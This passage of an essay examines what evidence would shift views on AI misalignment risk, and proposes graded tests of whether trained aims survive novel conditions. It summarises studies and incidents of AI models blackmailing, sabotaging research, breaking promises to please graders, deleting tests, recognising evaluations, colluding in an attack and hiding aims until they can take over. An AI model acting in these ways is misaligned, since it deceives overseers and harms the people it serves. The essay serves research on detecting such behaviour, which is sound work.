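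People can say what would change their minds and still be hard to hold to it. The observation they name might come only in the decisive regime, too late to be useful. It might have no threshold, so people can argue about whether it has happened, or no deadline, so they can keep waiting. It might concern what AI can do, or how well people understand it, while the core claim is about what trained systems value. They also might never say how much the observation would change their confidence.

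### A reply to Barak

In the discussion of his autumn 2025 review, Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI systems would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant gave two alternative conditions. The first was that models almost never fail safety tests on tasks within their abilities. They would hardly ever refuse a request they should accept, accept one they should refuse, push a user into psychosis, delete a whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. Companies say they will keep these problems under control, and the participant wanted to see them do it in the easy cases before anyone relied on the same methods in hard ones. The second condition was that people fully understand GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

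The participant added that neither result would probably change their "all-things-considered view", though either would substantially modify their expectations. This is compatible with the offer, because the participant believes that alignment consists of many problems and that these conditions concern only some of them. Suppose survival depends on solving five independent problems, each with an even chance of success. The chance of solving all five is 1/32, or about 3 percent. After one success it is 1/16, or about 6 percent, so a person can learn a lot about one problem and still expect disaster. But each success doubles the chance, so later ones raise it by more, and after four it is one half. Someone who reasons like this should be able to list the other problems and say what solving each would look like.

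Some of the book's defenders have implicitly committed themselves to more. Duncan Sabien, for example, holds that MIRI's core predictions about how machines would go wrong at present levels of sophistication are coming true, such as that they would deceive people and develop drives of their own. If that misbehaviour supports the theory, models that hardly ever misbehaved would have counted against it. In this remark, Sabien doesn't say how rare the misbehaviour would have had to be.

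Another participant warned Barak's respondent against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because researchers who think that way will treat any lower rate as progress. Tests record only the misbehaviour they catch:

observed rate = real rate × share caught

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases and the tests catch half of them, so the observed rate is 5 percent. The company trains the model on the cases the tests caught, and the observed rate falls to 0.5 percent. The model may now misbehave in only 1 percent of cases, or it may misbehave as often as before in ways that the tests catch one time in twenty.

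A third participant described a case in which this would be disastrous. Suppose that models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their aims, but can take over only at some higher level. Observed misbehaviour would disappear at the first level and stay absent until the second. Researchers could study only the models that were too weak to hide their aims, and these might differ from the others in important ways. Models would then meet the first condition while planning to take over. The respondent shared this worry, and had asked for models that "genuinely" scored near zero. The condition is therefore a good one only if researchers can also show that their tests still work on models that can hide their aims.

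Another critic thought superintelligence might come from a new method, and Barak replied that no evidence could change such a view. The critic answered that evidence was already coming in, since training on human ratings and monitoring models' written reasoning had both shown weaknesses. The critic expected both to fail in systems powerful enough to kill everyone. The critic also liked the idea of making Yudkowsky and Soares spell out their requirements, which might include deep insight into how models work, good governance, and AI that accepts correction even on hard tasks. The critic thought these requirements would probably be stricter than Barak could accept, but that stating them would still be useful.

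### Yudkowsky's market

Yudkowsky has made one commitment with a deadline. In 2022 he created a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, about whether researchers will find, by the end of 2026, a useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar in 2006. He chose 2006 as a rough date for before deep learning, and he decides the answer himself. *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful* gives the full terms.

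Yudkowsky began with an experiment on a model called GPT-J. Researchers found where it stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and altered it so that the model treated the tower as being in Rome. Yudkowsky doesn't count this, because a programmer decades ago could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). Finding that a model had learned an old statistical method wouldn't count either. He wants to know how language models do things that no earlier program could. When a trader asked for an example, he gave "Being able to talk like a person."

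Yudkowsky bet that nobody would find such a pattern in time, then sold his shares so he could judge the result without a conflict of interest. According to Manifold, the market's price fell from 26 percent, when 789 people had traded in it, to 11 percent, when 802 had, so the traders have mostly come to agree with him.

This was a bold prediction by Popper's standard. Yudkowsky wrote that people would not have "any inkling" of the thinking behind the models' newer abilities, so one clear discovery about that thinking would refute him. But it is hard to decide what counts as a discovery. One trader cited researchers who had reverse-engineered a small, simplified relative of a language model and found that it had learned what they called a novel method of optimisation. It isn't obvious whether the terms cover that finding, and Yudkowsky decides whether they do, even though his own prediction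 is at stake.

If the answer is no, it will also be hard to interpret. Another trader suggested that language models might consist of a dozen or so familiar ingredients, leaving only how they fit together to be discovered. People might then understand models rather well without finding anything that would have surprised a researcher in 2006. And even after a discovery, Yudkowsky could remain just as confident that trained values will diverge, because the market doesn't test that.

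Alignment researcher Leo Gao set a similar deadline in the Manifold market *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. Under Gao's terms, ELK remains a major problem even if it turns out to be easy in some current models, unless there is strong reason to expect the same in much more powerful ones. Gao wrote the novelty reply into the rules before the results came in, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse, but it means that success in current models can't settle the question without an argument that the success will carry over.

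### When the evidence would begin to count

Some worried researchers have partly committed themselves by saying at what point good behaviour would become informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did this in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. One difficulty he describes is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, because its work may be too complex for them to understand and its faults too subtle for them to catch. He thinks people haven't really met this difficulty yet, because they can still understand what current models do by reading the records. Reviewers sometimes use another model to help, but only because the records are long.

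This boundary is much easier to locate than the point at which an AI could take control, because a company can give its reviewers records with known faults and count how many they miss. But a search found no date for it, and no statement of how much Hubinger's confidence would change if alignment still held beyond it.

Hubinger also expects the difficulty to grow with each generation of models. In the discussion of his essay, Garriga-Alonso proposed that each aligned model could help people align the next, slightly smarter one. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope. But he thought that ability was growing exponentially, so that the gap between one model and the next would keep widening. A critic asked what units he was using. Suppose people compare the answers of two models and rate them as chess players are rated. If the newer model leads by D points, the chance that its answer wins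 is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A newer model that leads by 100 points wins 64 percent of the time. If every model leads the one before it by 100 points, the gap isn't widening, and the critic thought that published ratings looked roughly like this. Hubinger preferred to look at the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. If that length goes from one hour to two and then to four, the gap in hours doubles. But the critic could answer that each model is still one doubling ahead of the last. Whether the same progress confirms or refutes Hubinger's forecast therefore depends on the unit, and a forecast of this kind doesn't commit anyone to anything until they choose one.

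Another safety researcher wrote that it hardly mattered whether the language models of May 2025 were aligned, because they weren't capable enough. None of them could have written a business plan, founded a company and built it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help. People could easily tell whether a model had done that, and the researcher named it before any model had. But the researcher gave it only as an example of the ability they had in mind, and didn't promise to be reassured if a model did all this and behaved well.

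In another discussion, a participant tried to reconstruct Soares's view. On this reading, Soares expects any language model that can make a real difference to alignment research to be dangerous too, and GPT-2 caused no trouble mainly because it wasn't much good at thinking. If so, a model that clearly advanced alignment research and remained trustworthy would be evidence against him. Soares would have to commit to this himself, and it would be useful if he did, because companies badly want such a model and would build it before any AI could take over. A search found no such advance commitment in his published discussion with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky or in his essay arguing that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things. It also found no reply from MIRI to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

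### Kokotajlo's condition and a number

Kokotajlo told Barak what kind of failure would have to happen for people to get several chances to learn. An AI would scheme against the company that made it, take over the company's datacentre or win its leaders' trust, do further harm, and then get caught and shut down. Kokotajlo doesn't expect this to happen before an AI could succeed in taking over, but if he did, especially more than once, he would think that people could learn to control AI systems of that power.

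So failed takeovers would make Kokotajlo's forecast less pessimistic, though he added that the lessons might not apply to even more powerful systems. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet his condition because its target was another company.

The only commitment that includes a number is second-hand. Liam Donovan recalled that a participant in MIRI's published dialogues of 2021 and 2022 had promised to give a 40 percent chance to artificial general intelligence by 2040 if an AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Donovan asked the participant whether this was a misunderstanding or whether they had since changed their mind. An AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Donovan could ask such a specific question only because the promise included an event, a deadline and a probability. But the promise is about when powerful AI will arrive, and the participant could have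 kept it without becoming any more or less worried about what goals such an AI would have.

### What optimists have offered

Barak also answered his own question, naming two developments that might appear over the next few years and would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view over his own. AI systems might cross some threshold and become completely strategic, or someone might find a way to reach any level of intelligence without more computing power. He added that things could also go badly on his own gradual view, if collusion, scheming and deception grew with ability and alignment methods failed to keep up. He was cautiously optimistic at the time, partly because Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he had good reason to think was both its most capable and its most aligned model.

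Hundreds of AI agents colluded in an attack in July 2026, so Barak's critics could fairly ask whether that increase in collusion has begun. If it has, it counts against his cautious optimism but not against his belief in gradual change. He didn't say how much collusion would change his mind, so he can treat the attack as one of the many failures he expected people to learn from.

Garriga-Alonso named the assumptions his optimism depends on: each generation of models lets people align the next with less and less effort, the models' values do not drift further apart along the way, and intelligence keeps rising in roughly even steps. He wrote that it would be bad news for his view if any of these turned out to be wrong. Like Barak, he said which way the evidence would move him but not by how much.

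A search found no comparable commitment from Barnett, Pope or Nora Belrose, another researcher who has argued that AI will be easy to control.

### How the commitments compare

The table includes one forecast from an earlier exchange, in which an unnamed optimist predicted that models with far more computing power would accept correction about as readily as before.

| Observation | Before the decisive regime? | Threshold? | Date? | About values? | Change in confidence? |
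|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no failures on safety tests (reply to Barak) | Yes | Roughly | No | Yes | Direction only |
| Full understanding of GPT-2 Small (reply to Barak) | Yes | Roughly | No | No | Direction only |
| Unfamiliar pattern found in a language model (Yudkowsky) | Yes | Yes, in his judgement | End of 2026 | No | No |
| ELK no longer a major problem (Gao) | Yes | Partly, in Gao's judgement | October 2026 | No | No |
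| Repeated failed takeovers (Kokotajlo) | Yes | Roughly | No | Partly | Direction only |
| Olympiad gold medal (recalled by Donovan) | Yes | Yes | 2025 | No | Yes, to 40 percent |
| Completely strategic behaviour (Barak) | Yes | No | "Next few years" | Partly | Direction only |
| Values that drift between generations (Garriga-Alonso) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Direction only |
| Correction still works with 10 to 1,000 times the computing power (unnamed optimist) | Yes | Partly | "A few years" | Yes | No |

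None of these commitments passes all five tests. The Olympiad promise and the Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky each pass four, but both fail the test that matters most here because they have nothing to do with values. The commitments that do concern values, from both optimists and pessimists, have no firm date and no figure for how much confidence would change.

Pessimists have a reason for this that optimists lack. According to the before-and-after argument, good conduct in a system that can't take over is weak evidence about one that can, so a pessimist who accepts the argument won't promise to be much reassured by good conduct. Such a pessimist will naturally look to understanding models instead, because people who could read a model's motives directly wouldn't have to infer them from its conduct. This may be why Yudkowsky chose to bet on what researchers will find inside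 models. But a pessimist can still put a number on weak evidence. Lowering the probability of the core claim from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers its odds from 9:1 to 4:1. A pessimist who promised to do that after seeing almost no failures would be treating this result as 2.25 times as likely if the core claim is false as if it is true. An optimist could then ask why the figure wasn't higher, such as 5, and another pessimist could ask why it wasn't lower, such as 1.1.

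Without such figures, even a fairly specific claim about values is hard to settle. *AGI Ruin* claimed in 2022 that nobody knew how to train a system to care about particular things in the world, as opposed to its own inputs or reward. In the 2026 discussion of lc's review, one participant argued that this had turned out false, at least for inputs. Newer models delete a program's tests to get a clean report less often than earlier ones did, which suggests that developers can make a model care more about whether the program works. Another participant answered that nobody knows what is inside the models and that no method reliably controls what goes in. Both may be right about the models, since the first was asking whether training can influence a model's goals and the second whether anyone can be sure of the result.

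### Changing one's mind without a promise

Some people have become less worried without having said beforehand what would change their minds. One researcher reported thinking that misalignment is technically easier to deal with, at any given level of AI ability, than they used to. But they had also come to expect AI companies to handle it worse, so the two changes partly cancelled out. A person's overall estimate of disaster can therefore stay the same while their confidence in the core claim falls, and a commitment stated only in terms of the overall estimate would miss that change.

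One writer, in a long essay from early 2026, had also become less pessimistic over about five years, mainly because of what language models turned out to be like and because of progress in aligning them. By the writer's rough estimates, people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 into making steam engines reasonably safe and about three and a half million into rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. The writer thinks alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than that rocketry work, and guesses that it is 10 to 20 percent done.

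The writer also says what would follow if the guess were wrong. Clear evidence that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem would justify spending on that scale, and clear evidence that it resembles P versus NP, a computer science problem open since 1971, would make a pause the only rational course. Few others in the dispute have tied a change of policy to a finding in this way, but "clear evidence" still needs a definition.

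## Tests that both sides could agree on in advance

Pessimists expect trained values to fail under extreme novelty, which nobody can safely create. But researchers can expose a system to milder novelty and see whether it starts to depart from what they trained it to do. Both sides could agree beforehand on the conditions, the measurement and the meaning of each result.

### Measured steps away from training

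The researchers begin by choosing an aim, such as keeping promises to the user even when breaking one would help to finish the task. They train a system until it nearly always pursues that aim. Then they change its circumstances in steps, starting from the training conditions at step 0, and record a departure rate at each step n:

D(n) = trials at step n in which the system acts against the aim / all trials at step n

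A broken promise should count only if the system was able to keep it. A system that breaks a promise because it can't work the software hasn't shown that it values something else. To check that it is able, the researchers can give it an easier version of each task, in which it gives up nothing by keeping the promise, and leave out any task it still fails.

Choosing the steps is harder, because novelty has no single scale. One possible scale is time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies whether agents drift from an assigned goal as they work unsupervised for long periods. Researchers could also vary the subject matter, the amount of supervision, or the size of an opportunity to gain power.

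A change that looks trivial to people may also be large for a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Researchers therefore need several series of steps to find out whether a change that is small on their scale is also small for the model.

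### Three possible curves

Suppose researchers train a model to keep its promises and then test it at five steps. These invented figures show three ways the departure rate could change:

| Step | Flat | Steadily rising | Flat, then breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Tasks like those in training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1. Unfamiliar subjects | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 2. A week of work alone | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| 3. No sign that anyone is grading | 1% | 10% | 1% |
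| 4. An apparent chance to copy itself to outside computers | 1% | 13% | 40% |

Optimists expect the flat curve. That result would count against pessimists who thought trouble was likely by step 4, but hardly at all against those who had put almost all the probability on something more extreme.

If the model's behaviour departed steadily further from the trained aim as conditions became stranger, that would support the pessimists' core claim. Soares's remark about early humans gorging on honeycomb suggests this kind of steady rise. But it would also be the easiest failure to manage, because developers could estimate how far from training conditions they can safely go, try a remedy, and see within weeks whether the rise had become less steep. A steady rise would therefore count against pessimists who expect failure to come without warning, as well as against optimists who expect trained aims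 to carry over.

The breaking curve most resembles the history of contraception. It would strongly support the evolutionary prediction and weaken the optimists' hope of learning from gradual change, because nothing at steps 0 to 3 gave any warning. Researchers could still look for the change that made the model break its promises by adding smaller steps between 3 and 4, or by removing one feature of step 4 at a time.

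### A break beyond every measurement

The flat and breaking curves are identical until step 4, so a flat result never rules out a break at the next step. A gradual rise is much easier to detect. If a system makes no departures in N independent trials, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/N. After 3,000 trials without a departure, that limit is 0.1 percent. With enough trials, researchers can detect any rise in the rate, as well as a break at any step they can set up.

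The evolutionary prediction therefore escapes this kind of test only if the departure rate stays too low to measure at every step researchers can reach, and then jumps at one they can't. Pessimists have a serious candidate for that step, a real opportunity to take control, and nobody can run 3,000 trials of that. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations of this kind "dangerous inputs", and his plan for controlling an AI's motives starts with getting it to follow instructions on safe inputs.

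A pessimist who holds this version can't cite blackmail in a laboratory test as an early sign. They also have to explain why an opportunity to take control would matter so much when a week alone, a lack of supervision and smaller opportunities made no difference.

The usual explanation for the break is that the AI has other aims and is waiting until it can succeed. If so, ordinary trials won't reveal the break. But the explanation is also a claim about what the AI wants and believes before the decisive regime, so researchers can test it by looking for such beliefs inside the model, or by changing them and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

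### A coin and a piece of cheese

The best-known early experiments used simple game-playing agents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe one from 2022 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Shah and colleagues discussed the same kind of failure that year. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation, which means that the system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

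The shape of the curve would depend on the direction in which the experimenters moved the coin. If they moved it to the left along the floor, the agent would still pick it up on its way, however far they moved it. If they put it on a ledge just above the agent's path, the agent would run past it. The departure rate would therefore rise sharply after a very small move upward but stay flat over a long move to the left.

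*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that corrected a similar mistake. The researchers trained it to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. With more training it went straight to the cheese.

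The cheese agent improved because the cheese was away from the corner in most of its training mazes, whereas the coin was always at the right-hand end in the coin agent's training. Optimists can conclude that developers should look for situations in which pursuing the intended aim and pursuing its proxies lead to different behavior. Pessimists can answer that, for some proxies, this difference may appear only when an AI has real power.

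### Training that carried over and training that did not

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to the graded design, using language models. They wanted to remove the blackmail and similar misconduct that Anthropic had found in Claude 4 models. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, measuring the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

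| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test than the other examples were. In the test, the AI faces the temptation and can act on it, whereas in the advice training a user faces it and the AI only talks. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test.

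The two methods did equally well on the tempting scenarios but gave different results in situations further from the training. Direct training on similar temptations didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits that Kutasov and colleagues had kept separate, while the model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. The same thing happened in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

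The original failure supports the pessimists to some extent. Anthropic had taught Claude 4 good conduct almost entirely through ordinary chat, and this didn't carry over when the model could use tools and act for itself. The change in setting was modest, and the company hadn't expected it to cause trouble. To counteract the portrayals of hostile AIs that the model had read, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

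The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. But this training used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment didn't test whether the improvement would survive long training on coding problems, where cheating can earn rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent such cheating. They worked mainly with small and middle-sized models and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

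Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something similar with a cleaner comparison. They gave two models different documents about how an AI should behave, then trained both identically in good conduct, and the models could end up with different values. This is an experimental case of the barn painter's problem, since the same training was compatible with more than one set of values. But the researchers could influence which values the model acquired, which is what optimists hope for.

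In another experiment, part of the distance was a difference in model size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best remedies also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This gives some support to Christiano's hope that a method will carry over from one model to the next. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and the problem in the decisive regime may be one that nobody has measured.

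These successes may not be typical. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was giving a general judgement, while Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best methods they had found after many attempts. Together they count against the claim that trained values stop guiding behaviour in modestly new situations whatever developers do, and also against the assumption that good conduct will generalize by itself.

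### Models that follow the grader

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval will behave well at every step it predicts will be graded. Its curve should stay flat until the model predicts that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something bad. Training it in more situations won't necessarily help, because it can score as well in them as a model with the intended values.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what they believe. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, made two copies of each version, and trained the copies on invented articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other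 learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers got a similar result when honesty meant refusing to falsify regulatory reports. In tests of harmless coding-style preferences, the later versions also tended to side with the grader more often. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as the user and an invented European regulation, the gap changed much less.

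The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, each to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified each model's target on short programming tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. On one question of coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

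A model that keeps its promises only because it thinks honesty scores well looks trustworthy under ordinary observation. This experiment exposed such a model by running about 300 trials under each belief about what scores well. The results support the claims that training can produce aims its developers didn't intend and that more training can make this worse. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, they fit the comparison with human evolution less well, because o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on.

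The figures come from one training run, and these versions of o3 had received no safety training. As a side effect, both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the invented documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not reproduce the o3 result. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute that result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce grader-followers.

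### Why some traits spread in training

Researchers have begun to predict which traits a training process will make more common, using mathematics from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with the trait tend to have more offspring. Suppose half of a population has the trait and averages 1.2 offspring each, while the other half averages 1.0. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the trait's share rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045, from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent.

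*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of offspring. In one experiment, a very simple simulated agent's reward depended on a hidden quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions a trait that was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked the changes closely.

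Pessimists can use this experiment as a small, clear example of how training spreads a proxy. It doesn't answer Pope's objection that gradient descent resembles learning within a lifetime, and it doesn't show what the agent would do in new conditions. But in the experiment, training could not spread a trait that none of the agent's actions displayed. If language models work the same way, a pessimist who expects training to spread a dangerous trait should be able to find a little of it beforehand.

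Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general way to measure which training pressures drive such changes. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of coding problem, while a trick for one kind helps only with that kind. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become the dominant strategy if training is varied enough.

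This complicates the optimists' best remedy, which is more varied safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training made good conduct carry over better. But training on a wider variety of tasks that reward success may also make models better at pleasing graders, and such models would do well on most safety tests. A flatter curve could therefore mean that a model's values are more robust, or that it has learned to recognise what testers want.

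### When a model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues report that some models recognized simpler versions of their experiment as tests. One decided to follow the user because it expected graders to reward that. Another treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both gave the answer a well-meaning model would have given, so their answers were poor evidence of their values.

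When a model recognises some trials as tests, fewer trials show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 2,000 trials. If it never suspected a test, its departure rate when it isn't being tested is probably below 0.15 percent. But if it recognised 95 percent of the trials and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3 percent. If the researchers don't know how many trials it recognised, they can't calculate a limit.

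Bad results can mislead for a similar reason. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the beginning of a dramatic story. A model that thinks it is writing fiction may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. So pessimists who dismiss good conduct because the model knew it was being tested should also ask what the model believed when it misbehaved.

Asking the model, or reading its written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that examines the model's internal activity instead. One part translates this activity into ordinary language, and another tries to reconstruct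 the activity from that description. The researchers train both parts to make the reconstruction accurate. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they confirmed their findings by other methods.

With such a tool, researchers could calculate the departure rate using only the trials in which a model suspected nothing. The tool will make mistakes, so they should also check the whole test on a model that was deliberately given a bad aim.

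Both sides can also examine records of ordinary use, in which a model has less reason to suspect a test. These records could reveal behaviour that tests miss, as road driving did for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the tests. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. But ordinary use rarely includes the stranger steps, so it can't replace the experiments.

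### Two specimen commitments

The following terms are only an illustration, and nobody in the dispute has adopted them. They use the five steps from the promise-keeping table.

1. The subject is the most capable model whose developer agrees to take part by 1 June 2027. The developer trains it to keep explicit promises to users.
2. An outside laboratory runs 2,000 trials at each step. It designs steps 3 and 4 itself and keeps them secret until the training is over.
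3. The laboratory discards trials in which internal readings suggest that the model suspected a test. At least 1,000 must remain at each step.
4. It runs the same trials on a copy that it has trained to break promises whenever nobody seems to be checking. The test is valid only if that copy's departure rate reaches 20 percent at steps 3 and 4.
5. It decides whether the test is valid before it looks at the main model's departure rates, and publishes everything by 31 December 2027.
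6. The threshold is a departure rate of 2 percent at any step after step 0.

The pessimist and the optimist each state how probable they consider the core claim now, and how probable they will consider it after either result:

| | Now | If the rate stays below 2% at every step | If the rate reaches 2% at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Optimist | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

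The pessimist assumes a 75 percent chance of reaching the threshold if the core claim is true and a 25 percent chance if it is false. If the claim is true, that leaves a 25 percent chance that the break lies beyond step 4. This already accounts for the novelty reply, so the pessimist can't use it again afterwards. The optimist assumes chances of 60 and 15 percent. The 15 percent allows for ordinary training faults, so the optimist can't later dismiss a bad result as a bug that the next version will fix.

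Both sides have to use the same threshold. If the pessimist's threshold were 2 percent and the optimist's were 10 percent, a result of 5 percent would make each more confident of being right. Repeating the same five steps would teach them little, so the next experiment would need a sixth step.
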